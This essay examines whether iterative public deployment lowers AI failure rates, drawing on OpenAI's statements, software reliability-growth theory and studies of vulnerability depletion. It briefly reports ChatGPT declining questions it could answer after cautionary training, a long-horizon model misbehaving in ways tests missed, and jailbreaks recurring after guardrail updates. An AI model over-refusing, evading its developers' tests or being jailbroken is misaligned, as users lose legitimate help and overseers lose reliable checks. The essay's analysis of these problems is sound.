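# Does Iterative Public Deployment Reduce Failure Rates in AI Systems?

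## The claim and the five premises it needs

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system in stages, learning from its use, and changing it or its successor before a wider release. The early stages may reach only staff or a few chosen customers. The last stage is usually public deployment, when anyone can sign up or pay to use the system. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long argued publicly for the practice as a safety measure. The same reasoning is used in other kinds of engineering. People use a product and find faults, the maker fixes them, and later users encounter fewer. Whether this holds for AI systems is a question with several parts, and OpenAI's own account has changed over seven years.

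### From GPT-2 to July 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user supplies. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld it, fearing that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam, and published a much smaller version instead (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In May it adopted what it called staged release, "the gradual release of a family of models over time". According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter. OpenAI released a version half the full size in August and the full model in November.

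OpenAI staged the release to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they might do to society, and look at the effects of each release before the next one. It did not use the stages to repair the model. In November it released the same model it had described in February, and it could not change or recall a copy once someone had downloaded it. When OpenAI summed up the nine months, it reported that readers found the text convincing, that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda, that a detector caught about 95% of the model's output, and that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

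Repair became practical in June 2020, when OpenAI began to offer its models through an API, which lets outside developers send requests to a model that the company still controls. OpenAI could now monitor requests, cut off a customer, or replace the model with a better one. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the first two years. Staff had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but the hundreds of actors they caught misusing GPT-3 included people advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Staff wrote that deployment had taught them far more than research alone could have.

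That is a claim about knowledge. The claim that iterative deployment makes AI safer became prominent with ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) introduced as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". A few months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) called learning from real-world use "a critical component" of making AI systems safer over time.

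The central statement is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early March 2025. OpenAI argued that AI improves continuously rather than in one sudden leap, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and gave its first handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious outlook. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped to write both the GPT-2 announcement and the lessons of 2022, objected. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its history and of favouring release unless someone can produce incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a point about the history, because OpenAI did release GPT-2 in steps over nine months, which is much like iterative deployment. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive,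 gave a different account in *Our principles*, an essay of April 2026. He wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a new case in which a model built to work alone for long periods had misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The users were OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI monitored their use and could pause their access at will. The episode is therefore decent evidence for release in stages but rather weak evidence for public deployment, which exposes far more people before anyone can react. OpenAI's more recent safety procedure, *Managing frontier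 AI risk* (November 2026), has separate safeguards for research, internal use and external use.

### Three benefits, often run together

OpenAI's statements contain at least three separate benefits, and it is possible to accept one and reject another.

One is that society adapts. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argued that a gradual arrival of powerful AI gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand it, adjust the economy and put regulation in place. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, was OpenAI's name for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) This could be true even if developers never fixed their models. People who have seen convincing machine-written text may learn to distrust it, which protects them even if the model is as easy to misuse as before. The staged release of GPT-2 was largely an example of this.

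Another premise is that developers learn. The surprises of 2020 to 2022 are examples of this, but developers can know about a flaw without being able to remove it. OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. At launch, the company warned of this flaw and said it was hard to fix, partly because the training process had no source of truth to check answers against.

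The third benefit, a lower failure rate, is the one in dispute. In its 2023 account, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual content. It credited users for the second improvement, because their reports of wrong answers had been a main source of data. But GPT-4 was also a new and more capable model, and staff had spent more than six months making it safer before they released it publicly. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from public use, or how much OpenAI would have got without it from a stronger model and longer testing.

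Developers also have reasons to release that have little to do with safety. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the case for iterative deployment was primarily a business case, which the safety case happened to support for now. He may well be right. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety claim false, but it is a reason to want better evidence than the developer's word.

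### Flaws, failures and exposure

A flaw is a lasting property of a system that makes it fail on some inputs. A failure is one occasion on which the system does what it should not. One flaw may cause a million failures or none, depending on how often users supply an input that triggers it. A flaw that shows up in one conversation in a thousand causes a hundred times as many failures as a hundred flaws combined that each show up in one conversation in ten million.

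Exposure is the amount of use, in conversations, tasks, miles driven or whatever unit suits the system. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, so that

failures = failure rate × exposure.

Suppose a chatbot fails 100 times in every million uses, and people use it a million times a day. It fails 100 times a day. The developer then reduces the rate to 10 failures in a million, while use grows to 20 million a day. Each use is now one-tenth as likely to fail, but the chatbot fails 200 times a day. To keep the daily number at 100, the developer would have had to reduce the rate to 5 in a million. Similarly, the 82% fall in GPT-4's rate no longer reduces the number of failures once people send about five and a half times as many such requests.

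The incident count measures how much harm occurs, while the failure rate measures whether the system has improved. The count can rise even as iterative deployment lowers the rate, so a growing list of incidents doesn't prove that release and repair has failed. A company can't cite a shrinking list as proof of improvement either, because incidents also become fewer when users leave or when nobody looks for them. The number of flaws found is an even worse guide, because it rises with the number of people searching.

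Failure rates can also mislead because they depend on the unit chosen. An agent, an AI system that takes many actions by itself towards a goal, may take a thousand steps in one task. If each step fails with a probability of one in 10,000, independently of the others, a task of ten steps fails about once in a thousand attempts, and a task of a thousand steps about once in ten. The rate per task can therefore rise almost a hundredfold because users hand over longer jobs, even if the rate per step stays the same. Failure rates also depend on the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system encounters in use. A fair comparison of two rates needs the same unit and a similar profile, but the profile of an AI system seldom stays the same for long.

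### The five premises

For release and repair to lower the failure rate of AI systems at an acceptable price, five things have to be true.

1. Use brings flaws to light, and developers learn of them.
2. Fixes remove more flaws than they add.
3. The remaining supply of flaws is small enough, and refills slowly enough, for removal to matter.
4. The gain carries over to the next system and to new uses.
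5. People can bear the failures that happen on the way.

Together, the first three premises imply that the failure rate falls for a single system in steady use. The fourth extends that gain over time. The fifth is that the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which could be false even if the other four premises are true.

OpenAI's own experience is the strongest support for premise 1, but Jin and Lee (2025) also give a theoretical argument for it in *Position*, as part of a case for "antifragile" AI safety. "Antifragile" is Nassim Taleb's word for things that improve under shocks. Jin and Lee compare the plan that would do best in the real world with the plan that looks best in the developers' picture of the world. The robustness gap is the difference between what the two plans achieve in reality. If the developers' picture treats some rare disaster as impossible, further training on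 data drawn from that picture will not close the gap. The missing case has to come from outside the picture, and use of the system is one possible source. The argument assumes that somebody notices the failures, since a flaw that causes failures nobody reports will survive any number of releases. OpenAI staff ended their write-up of the lessons of 2022 by asking what kinds of incident they might still be failing to detect.

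Early attempts at repair ran into problems, even though premise 2 seems obvious. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because it feared that people would use the model to write long misleading articles. It then learned from a pilot study that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI also found that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, which replaces one kind of failure with another. A fix also has to reach the people who use the system. Mowshowitz separates open from closed iterative deployment because a developer that keeps control of its model has much better options when something goes wrong than one that has given it away.

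Premise 3 concerns the number of flaws. Fixing ten flaws will change what users encounter if the system has twenty, but not if it has ten million, unless those ten caused most of the trouble. An early sign that the number might be large came in the launch notes for ChatGPT, where OpenAI reported that the model could claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the question was slightly rephrased. If small changes in wording can determine whether the model succeeds, a great many inputs may fail. New flaws may also appear as old ones are fixed. Jin and Lee note that jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model give help that it is trained to refuse, often appear within days of each update to a model's guardrails, and they warn that new weaknesses can emerge faster than any cycle of patches. They hope for systems that gain from each attack, but by their own account the existing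 examples mostly show parts of that effect, such as quick adaptation or repeated patching.

Premise 4 matters because developers keep replacing their models, so a gain that doesn't carry over to the next model is short-lived. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its code-writing model, had shaped the new system's safeguards, and that it would apply lessons from ChatGPT to later systems. By 2025 it was more guarded, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), went further and called generalisation the fundamental challenge of aligning AI, that is, of getting it to try to do the right thing by human standards. As models become more capable, people use them in situations less like those they were trained on, and what the models learned in training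 may not carry over. Pachocki was writing about values rather than repairs, but a repair that consists of further training faces much the same difficulty.

OpenAI itself has qualified premise 5 more than once. Its 2023 essay proposed deploying less powerful versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, which makes sense as long as the early failures do little harm. The same essay allowed that the balance could one day shift against deployment, and the company's 2025 statement mentioned keeping some future models in secure settings or among trusted users. By August 2026, OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing too, and had reported a two-week pause in part of its training. A month later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed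 requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This would require evidence before the model gains further experience, whereas iterative deployment gets much of its evidence from the experience itself. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment at the level of risk in 2025, but only if developers use it in part to find out when to stop.

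## How removing flaws lowers a failure rate, in theory

The first three premises together describe what engineers call reliability growth, a fall in a system's failure rate as people find and remove its flaws. Engineers have modelled it for ordinary software since the early 1970s. The models don't depend on how a system works inside, so they could apply to a chatbot as well as to an operating system if a few conditions hold. The basic models describe the best case, in which the developer hears of every failure and fixes the flaw at once.

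### The basic model

If a flaw causes failures at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per use, the chance that it causes no failure in the first t uses is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A flaw with a rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of causing no failure in 1,000 uses, but less than one chance in 20,000 of causing none in 10,000.

Now suppose that the developer removes the flaw the first time it causes a failure. After t uses, the flaw may have gone, in which case it adds nothing to the failure rate. Or it may remain, with probability e^(−λt), and add λ. Its average contribution is therefore λe^(−λt). A system has many flaws, each with its own λ, and adding up their contributions gives

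expected failure rate after t uses = Σ λe^(−λt),

where Σ means the sum over all the flaws. By then the developer can expect to have found Σ (1 − e^(−λt)) of them. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that several well-known models of software reliability are versions of this one. They differ mainly in what they assume about the individual rates.

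The simplest assumption is that every flaw has the same rate, b. If there are N flaws at the start, the developer finds N(1 − e^(−bt)) of them by time t, so the number found rises quickly at first and then levels off near N. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) uses this model, but treats N as an average because the true number of flaws is random. The failure rate is Nbe^(−bt), which falls by the same proportion in every equal stretch of use, so if the first million uses halve it, the next million halve it again.

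Real flaws are unlikely to be so uniform. A system might have 10 common flaws, each of which causes a failure once in 1,000 uses; 1,000 uncommon flaws, each with a rate of one in a million; and a million rare flaws, each with a rate of one in a billion. The common flaws contribute 0.01 to the failure rate, the uncommon ones 0.001 and the rare ones another 0.001. The system starts at 0.012 failures per use, or about one failure in 83 uses. The table covers its first billion uses. The last column is for a system with the same number of flaws and the same starting rate, but in which each flaw contributes equally to that rate.

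| Uses so far | Failure rate | Flaws found | Failure rate if all flaws were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 0.0019 | 205 | 0.012 |
| 10 million | 0.00099 | 10,960 | 0.011 |
| 1 billion | 0.00037 | 633,000 | 0.00000007 |

The ten common flaws are almost certainly gone within 10,000 uses, and by then the failure rate is a sixth of what it was. Halving the rate again, to 0.00099, takes about 10 million uses and leaves 99% of the rare flaws in place. Lowering it further to 0.00037 takes a hundred times as many uses and more than 600,000 more repairs. Together, those repairs lower the rate by about a sixteenth as much as removing the ten common flaws did.

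The system with equal flaws barely improves for 10 million uses and then becomes almost perfect. When some flaws cause failures more often than others, improvement is faster at first and slower later. The failure rate initially falls by Σλ² per use, the sum of the squares of the flaws' individual failure rates. For a given number of flaws and total failure rate, that sum is smallest when all the flaws are equal. So a developer who sees rapid improvement in the first months after a release has probably found the common flaws and shouldn't expect the same pace to continue.

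Repair still cuts the number of failures in a billion uses from 12 million to about 633,000, one for each flaw found. A popular chatbot with 20 million uses a day would reach a billion uses in 50 days. The model assumes that the developer would notice, diagnose and repair all 633,000 flaws in that time, more than 12,000 a day, which is hard to imagine.

### A bound that needs no knowledge of the rates

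Developers don't know the rates of flaws they haven't found. Fortunately, the formula gives a guarantee without them. After t uses, a flaw with a high rate has probably gone, and a flaw with a very low rate hardly matters. The worst flaw is somewhere in between. To find it, differentiate λe^(−λt) with respect to λ, which gives (1 − λt)e^(−λt). This is zero when λ = 1/t, and a flaw with that rate has an expected contribution of 1/(et). No flaw can contribute more on average, so a system that started with N flaws has an expected failure rate of at most

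N/(et).

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) published this bound in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. In the worked example, N is 1,001,010. After 100,000 uses the bound is 3.7 failures per use, which is too high to be useful. After 10 million uses it is 0.037, about 37 times the true figure. After a billion uses it is 0.00037, almost exactly the true figure, because each of the million rare flaws then has the worst possible rate, 1/t.

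The bound is inversely proportional to use, so ten times as much use guarantees a tenfold improvement in the worst case. But it is also proportional to N, the number of flaws, so it is not very informative if a developer doesn't know whether a system contains a thousand flaws or a billion. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, later obtained a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as earlier research had suggested.

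A flaw may also cause several failures before developers repair it. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, showed that if a flaw causes d failures on average before it is repaired, the bound becomes Nd/(et), which is the same as dividing the amount of use by d. If only one failure in a thousand leads to a repair, a billion uses have the same effect as a million would if every failure led to one, and the failure rate in the example is 0.0014 instead of 0.00037. Most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot presumably don't report it, so d could well be large for AI systems.

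### How much flaws vary, and why growth slows

The classic evidence on real flaws is a 1984 study by Ed Adams, who traced failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprinted the figures in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. On average, 33.4% of the flaws were so rare that a typical user would encounter each of them about once in 5,000 years. Another 1.4% would each appear at least once every five years, and these accounted for 53.7% of the failures a typical user would see. The two rarest classes of flaw made up 61.6% of all flaws but caused 2.9% of the failures. These proportions were similar across products, with the 5,000-year class making up between 31% and 34% of the flaws in each.

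If one user would encounter a flaw once in 5,000 years, someone among 100 users will encounter it about every 50 years, and someone among 10,000 users about every six months. This is the strongest theoretical argument for wide release, because a small pilot is very unlikely to reveal such flaws. But removing one does little to lower the failure rate, because each user would so rarely have encountered it.

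Putting Adams's averages into the basic formula also gives a rough estimate of how quickly the failure rate falls. If users share their failure reports and the developer repairs each flaw immediately, the rate falls to 38% of its starting value after 10 years of combined use, 12% after 100 years and 2.4% after 1,000 years. The true percentages would be somewhat higher, because Adams could count only flaws that somebody had already run into.

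A tenfold increase in use therefore lowers the failure rate by less than a factor of ten. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why measured failure rates in large systems fall roughly as k/t, where k is a constant, even though the chance that any single flaw survives falls exponentially. Part of their reasoning is that if every failure leads to the removal of one flaw, the number of flaws found equals the number of failures so far. Because the failure rate has been falling, that number must be at least t times the current rate. It also can't exceed N, the number of flaws at the start, so the current rate is at most N/t. This is a cruder version of Bishop and Bloomfield's bound.

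Brady and colleagues went further and argued that large systems follow k/t closely over a wide range of t. This happens when flaws are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, with as many causing failures at rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so that another batch is always about to surface. They found that Adams's data fitted this pattern well for the rarer flaws. Among the more frequent ones, the number of flaws rose more steeply as they became rarer, which makes the failure rate at first fall even more slowly than 1/t, so it would be wrong to treat 1/t as a law.

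A system's failure rate tends to fall as 1/t when the rates of its flaws are well spread. The worked example departs badly from this pattern between 10,000 and 10 million uses because it has no flaws with rates between one in 1,000 and one in a million.

In practice the rule means that a large system's expected time to its next failure is, at best, about as long as it has already been tested. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system that did much worse. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had improved reliability less than fourfold, and the estimated time to the next failure was only about a seventieth of the time the system had already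 run.

Brady and colleagues also found that a rarely used component contributes as much to the overall failure rate as a constantly used one of similar quality, because people test it proportionally less. In a product with many different uses, such as a chatbot, heavy use for homework therefore does little to remove the flaws that appear only when somebody asks about tax law.

### What a record of use can prove

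A developer may also want to cite a deployed system's record as evidence that it is safe. Suppose the system has been used n times without failing. If the true probability of failure per use is p, the chance of such a record is about e^(−np), which is below 5% whenever p is greater than 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n, as Miller (1988) calculated in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*.

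Three million uses without a failure are thus enough to show a failure rate below one in a million, as long as somebody would have noticed a failure. A chatbot with 20 million uses a day could reach three million in under four hours.

The usual benchmark for airliners is much stricter, at one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In his 1988 report, Miller explained this number with a rough calculation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying up to ten hours a day for 30 years, accumulates about 100 million hours, so at that rate the chance of even one such failure in the fleet's lifetime is roughly 10%. But showing with 99% confidence that software meets the benchmark would take 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without failure.

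Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about the system and then sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again, and a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. An observer who starts out more confident needs less testing, but also needs grounds for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini worked out that someone who wants a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and will test for only 1,000, essentially has to start with that belief.

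A developer could instead extrapolate from the trend of past repairs, but observing enough repairs would take impractically long when the target failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but directly testing for that failure rate would still take 114 years with 10,000 copies.

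Popular AI systems have far more than 10,000 copies running, so their developers can demonstrate much lower failure rates per use than the makers of flight software could. But more use also creates more chances to fail, which offsets much of this advantage. For any product, a developer needs about ten billion uses without a failure to have even odds that the next ten billion will also be free of failures.

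Repairs also make it harder to show that a program is reliable. A bad fix can do any amount of damage, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Miller suggested treating the software as a new program after each fix. A developer who follows that advice and updates a model every few weeks can never have more than a few weeks of evidence about the current version.

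Regulators and standards bodies have largely accepted these limits. Guidance for airborne software in 1985 set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave sufficiently trustworthy results. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the pessimistic form of the Bayesian calculation to systems that have sometimes failed, but the calculation still starts from prior beliefs.

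Evidence of safety can also come from sources other than a system's record in use. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) considered a small safety program that has, on independent grounds, a 90% chance of containing no dangerous flaw. Its chance of operating without a dangerous failure never drops below 90%, however long it runs. This kind of argument depends on a design simple enough to analyse, which a large neural network does not have.

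### What the model assumes

A flaw's rate λ depends on the operational profile as well as on the flaw itself. If people start using a system differently, flaws that rarely caused failures can begin to cause them often. In the worked example, 990,000 rare flaws remain after 10 million uses. If a change in use made just 1% of them a thousand times as frequent, the failure rate would rise from 0.00099 to about 0.011, almost back to where it started. Brady and colleagues described a mild version of this from their own experience of software development. When a team of testers reaches the point of diminishing returns and passes the program to another tester, the newcomer quickly finds important bugs. Attackers are a more serious problem for the model because they choose their inputs deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

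The model also assumes that the system stays the same apart from repairs. In real products, developers replace old code or old models with new ones, and this churn brings new flaws. Brady and colleagues worked out the consequences for a biological species, in which mutation keeps adding defects while selection removes them. The failure rate then approaches k/t plus a constant equal to the rate at which new defects arrive. The same arithmetic applies to software. If updates add one new flaw for every 10,000 uses, and each flaw eventually causes a failure, the system will end up failing about once in 10,000 uses however diligently the developer repairs it, and the developer can lower that rate only by adding fewer flaws.

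Time in these formulas means the amount of use or search effort, and calendar time is a poor substitute. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, applied such models to several releases at the computer maker Tandem and found that hours of execution worked as a measure of testing, while calendar time and the number of test cases did not. If testers go on holiday, they stop reporting new bugs, and a curve of bugs found by calendar date flattens just as it would if few bugs were left to find.

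Even with the right measure, a discovery curve is easy to misread. Miller generated artificial data in which bugs appeared at a constant rate, with no improvement. He then compared the data with two curves, the true straight line and one that bends as bugs become scarcer. Both fitted about equally well over the period observed, but the straight line predicted nearly twice as many bugs as the bending curve over the next period of equal length. The same problem arises when researchers fit growth models to counts of security vulnerabilities.

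Finally, the basic model assumes that flaws don't interact and that every repair works. Miller's 1985 report mentions experiments in which a program with two bugs failed more often than expected from each bug's separate effect. Littlewood and Strigini noted that some large programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

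## Whether finding vulnerabilities uses up the supply

Premise 3 requires the supply of flaws to be small enough, and to refill slowly enough, for removing them to matter. The best long record for testing this is that of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. People have hunted them for decades, and public databases list them by date. In open-source projects, whose source code anyone can read, researchers can also trace a vulnerability to the change that introduced it. If hunting depletes the supply, each new vulnerability should on average take more effort to find than the last.

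Evidence up to 2025 suggests that finding vulnerabilities slowly uses up the supply in old code that developers leave alone, but may not in a product that keeps changing. Researchers took almost twenty years to reach this conclusion, partly because the number of vulnerabilities found can fall for several reasons. Their data predate the 2026 surge in vulnerabilities found by AI.

### Four operating systems with no clear decline

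In 2002, the US standards agency NIST added 1,307 vulnerabilities to ICAT, its public index. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used the index to examine whether finding vulnerabilities had made software measurably better.

Rescorla began with four releases of operating systems. A release has a fixed set of vulnerabilities on the day it comes out, so if patches add no new ones, the supply can only shrink. He counted the vulnerabilities found in each quarter of a release's life and fitted a straight line to the counts. In the table, the trend is the slope of that line, and the p-value is the probability of a slope at least that steep, in either direction, if the true rate were constant.

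| Release | Date | Vulnerabilities found | Trend (finds per quarter, each quarter) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Researchers usually call a trend significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. Rescorla also tried the exponential curve of Goel and Okumoto, with the same result. The counts for Windows NT were so irregular that the fit failed.

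But the lack of a significant decline doesn't show that there was none. In the best-fitting exponential for Red Hat, the rate halves about every 20 months, which would be rapid depletion, but the margin of error is so wide that a constant rate is also plausible. Three years of data and a few dozen vulnerabilities were too little to tell the two apart. A decline would have been easier to detect in the Windows NT and Solaris data, which each cover about seven years and more than 100 vulnerabilities.

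To get more data, Rescorla took 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs and grouped them by the year in which the faulty code was first released. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. The 2000 group narrowly missed significance, then narrowly reached it when he added about 100 vulnerabilities he had dated by hand. He took this instability as a sign of artefacts in the analysis.

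When he combined all the years, the number of vulnerabilities found did fall with age, and the most favourable estimate was that half were found within about 2.5 years. He thought this too optimistic. His data covered only about six years, so a program released near the end of that period could contribute vulnerabilities found soon after release but none found years later. The fitted curve also implied that the programs had started with only 1,521 vulnerabilities and that people had already found 91% of them, which is hard to believe of a list that included Windows and Linux. Severe vulnerabilities, if anything, ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

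Rescorla could not rule out the possibility that finding vulnerabilities has no effect on the supply. He argued that publishing them might do more harm than good. Whether it does also depends on how often someone else would have found them.

### A good fit and a poor forecast

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, thought better data might give a different answer. ICAT's dates could be off by months, and people who reported a vulnerability had often tested only the latest version of a program, which made old vulnerabilities look new.

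He then studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public record of every change to the code, because it was a case that favoured depletion. For each vulnerability, he searched the record for the dates when the faulty code was written and repaired. This gave him 39 vulnerabilities that were present in version 2.2, released in December 1997, and were discovered over the next 30 months.

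Ozment tried ten reliability-growth models on the monthly counts, and two fitted acceptably. One estimated an original supply of about 50 vulnerabilities, with 11 still to find, and the other estimated about 43, with 4 still to find. If either estimate was right, people had found between 79% and 91% of the supply in two and a half years.

A good fit is weak evidence that finding vulnerabilities uses up the supply. Both models assume the supply is limited, so they can estimate how many vulnerabilities remain if that is true, but they can't show that it is. Ozment acknowledged that models without depletion might fit his data too, a point he credited to Rescorla. With ten models and only 39 vulnerabilities, one or two of the models might also fit by chance.

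One of the successful models assumed that discoveries would start slowly, speed up as people learned the system and then tail off. This was also odd, because most of the code was already years old. Ozment suggested that OpenBSD's public claim to be "number one" in security had attracted vulnerability hunters. If so, the later decline in discoveries might mean only that some of them had left.

We can test such a model better by comparing its predictions with what people find next. Ozment and Schechter (2006) soon made this possible with *Milk or Wine*, which followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from version 2.3, released in May 1998 with almost entirely the same code as version 2.2. People had found 27 vulnerabilities in this old code by the middle of 2000, when the earlier data ended, and they found another 60 by November 2005.

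The two models had predicted that 4 or 11 would remain, and the one confidence interval Ozment gave went up only to 18. The comparison isn't exact, because the later study used more databases and version 2.3 contained a little new code, but those differences could hardly explain such a large gap. The fitted curves also levelled off too early, in the last year of the earlier data. People found 11 vulnerabilities in the old code that year and 24 the next. Ozment later added a note to his 2005 paper in which he told readers to use the new results, which showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly.

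### Old code and new code in OpenBSD

Even so, Ozment and Schechter found the clearest evidence of depletion in any of these studies. They split the study period in half and counted reports of vulnerabilities in the code that predated it. The count fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) didn't overlap. A separate trend test showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD and Red Hat, which may be why he saw nothing conclusive.

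The decline was slow. Using the only one of seven models that fitted acceptably, Ozment and Schechter estimated that vulnerability reports for the old code fell from one every 20 days to one every 42. Half of the old vulnerabilities that people found had survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. The median for all old vulnerabilities must be longer, because some were still undiscovered when the study ended. The model also implied that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, but this estimate is less trustworthy than the measured decline because the previous forecast failed.

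OpenBSD's users run new code as well as old. Of the 140 vulnerabilities found during the study, 87 (62%) were in code that predated the study. At least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first, so the old code contributed vulnerabilities roughly in proportion to its size. But the old code's share of vulnerabilities changed over time. The table uses Ozment and Schechter's counts to compare the first seven versions with the last seven, omitting version 3.0 in the middle. OpenBSD releases a new version about every six months, so each row covers roughly three and a half years.

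| Current version at the time | Found in code from before the study | Found in newer code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 29 | 31 | 60 |

The number of vulnerabilities found in the old code fell by almost half, but the number found in the newer code rose by more than two-thirds, so the total fell by only 18%. This is the churn described in the previous section, and it happened in a project whose developers cared more about security than most. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months has even less old, stable material to benefit from.

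The newer code may have attracted extra attention because some of it was security software. Version 2.4 introduced OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and the new code in that version had 33 known vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the old code. Ozment and Schechter found no significant relationship between how much code a version added or changed and how many vulnerabilities it introduced, but they had only eight versions to compare.

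### Other reasons for a curve to bend

All these studies use calendar time, which is a poor substitute for search effort. Vulnerabilities seldom cause obvious failures in ordinary use, so somebody usually has to search for them. Hours of skilled searching would therefore be the best measure, but nobody records them. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain, and Ozment and Schechter had no better measure.

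Changes in how developers work can also look like depletion. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) counted vulnerability fixes in the Mozilla family of programs, which includes the browser Firefox. The rate fell by 93%, from about 1.4 fixes a day in 2007 to under 0.1. But Mozilla's developers were moving their work to a different code repository, and all activity in the old one had dwindled, so the move probably explains the fall. Neuhaus and Plattner found no evidence of a decline in the Apache web server or Tomcat, though they had only 66 usable vulnerability reports for Apache and 21 for Tomcat. All three products kept changing, so these results don't contradict the improvement in OpenBSD's old code.

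Interest in a program also tends to fade as it ages. If bug hunters move on to newer software, they will find fewer vulnerabilities in the old version, however many remain. Conversely, when a program becomes more popular or search tools improve, people may keep finding vulnerabilities at the same rate even as the supply shrinks, so a steady rate doesn't prove that the supply is endless.

Another problem is that every study ends before all the vulnerabilities are found. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code in each release generally fell over time in both products. However, half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities were fixed more than 477 days after the release that introduced them. A version released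 477 days before the data ended might therefore show only half of the vulnerabilities it introduced, and the most recent versions would look safer than they were.

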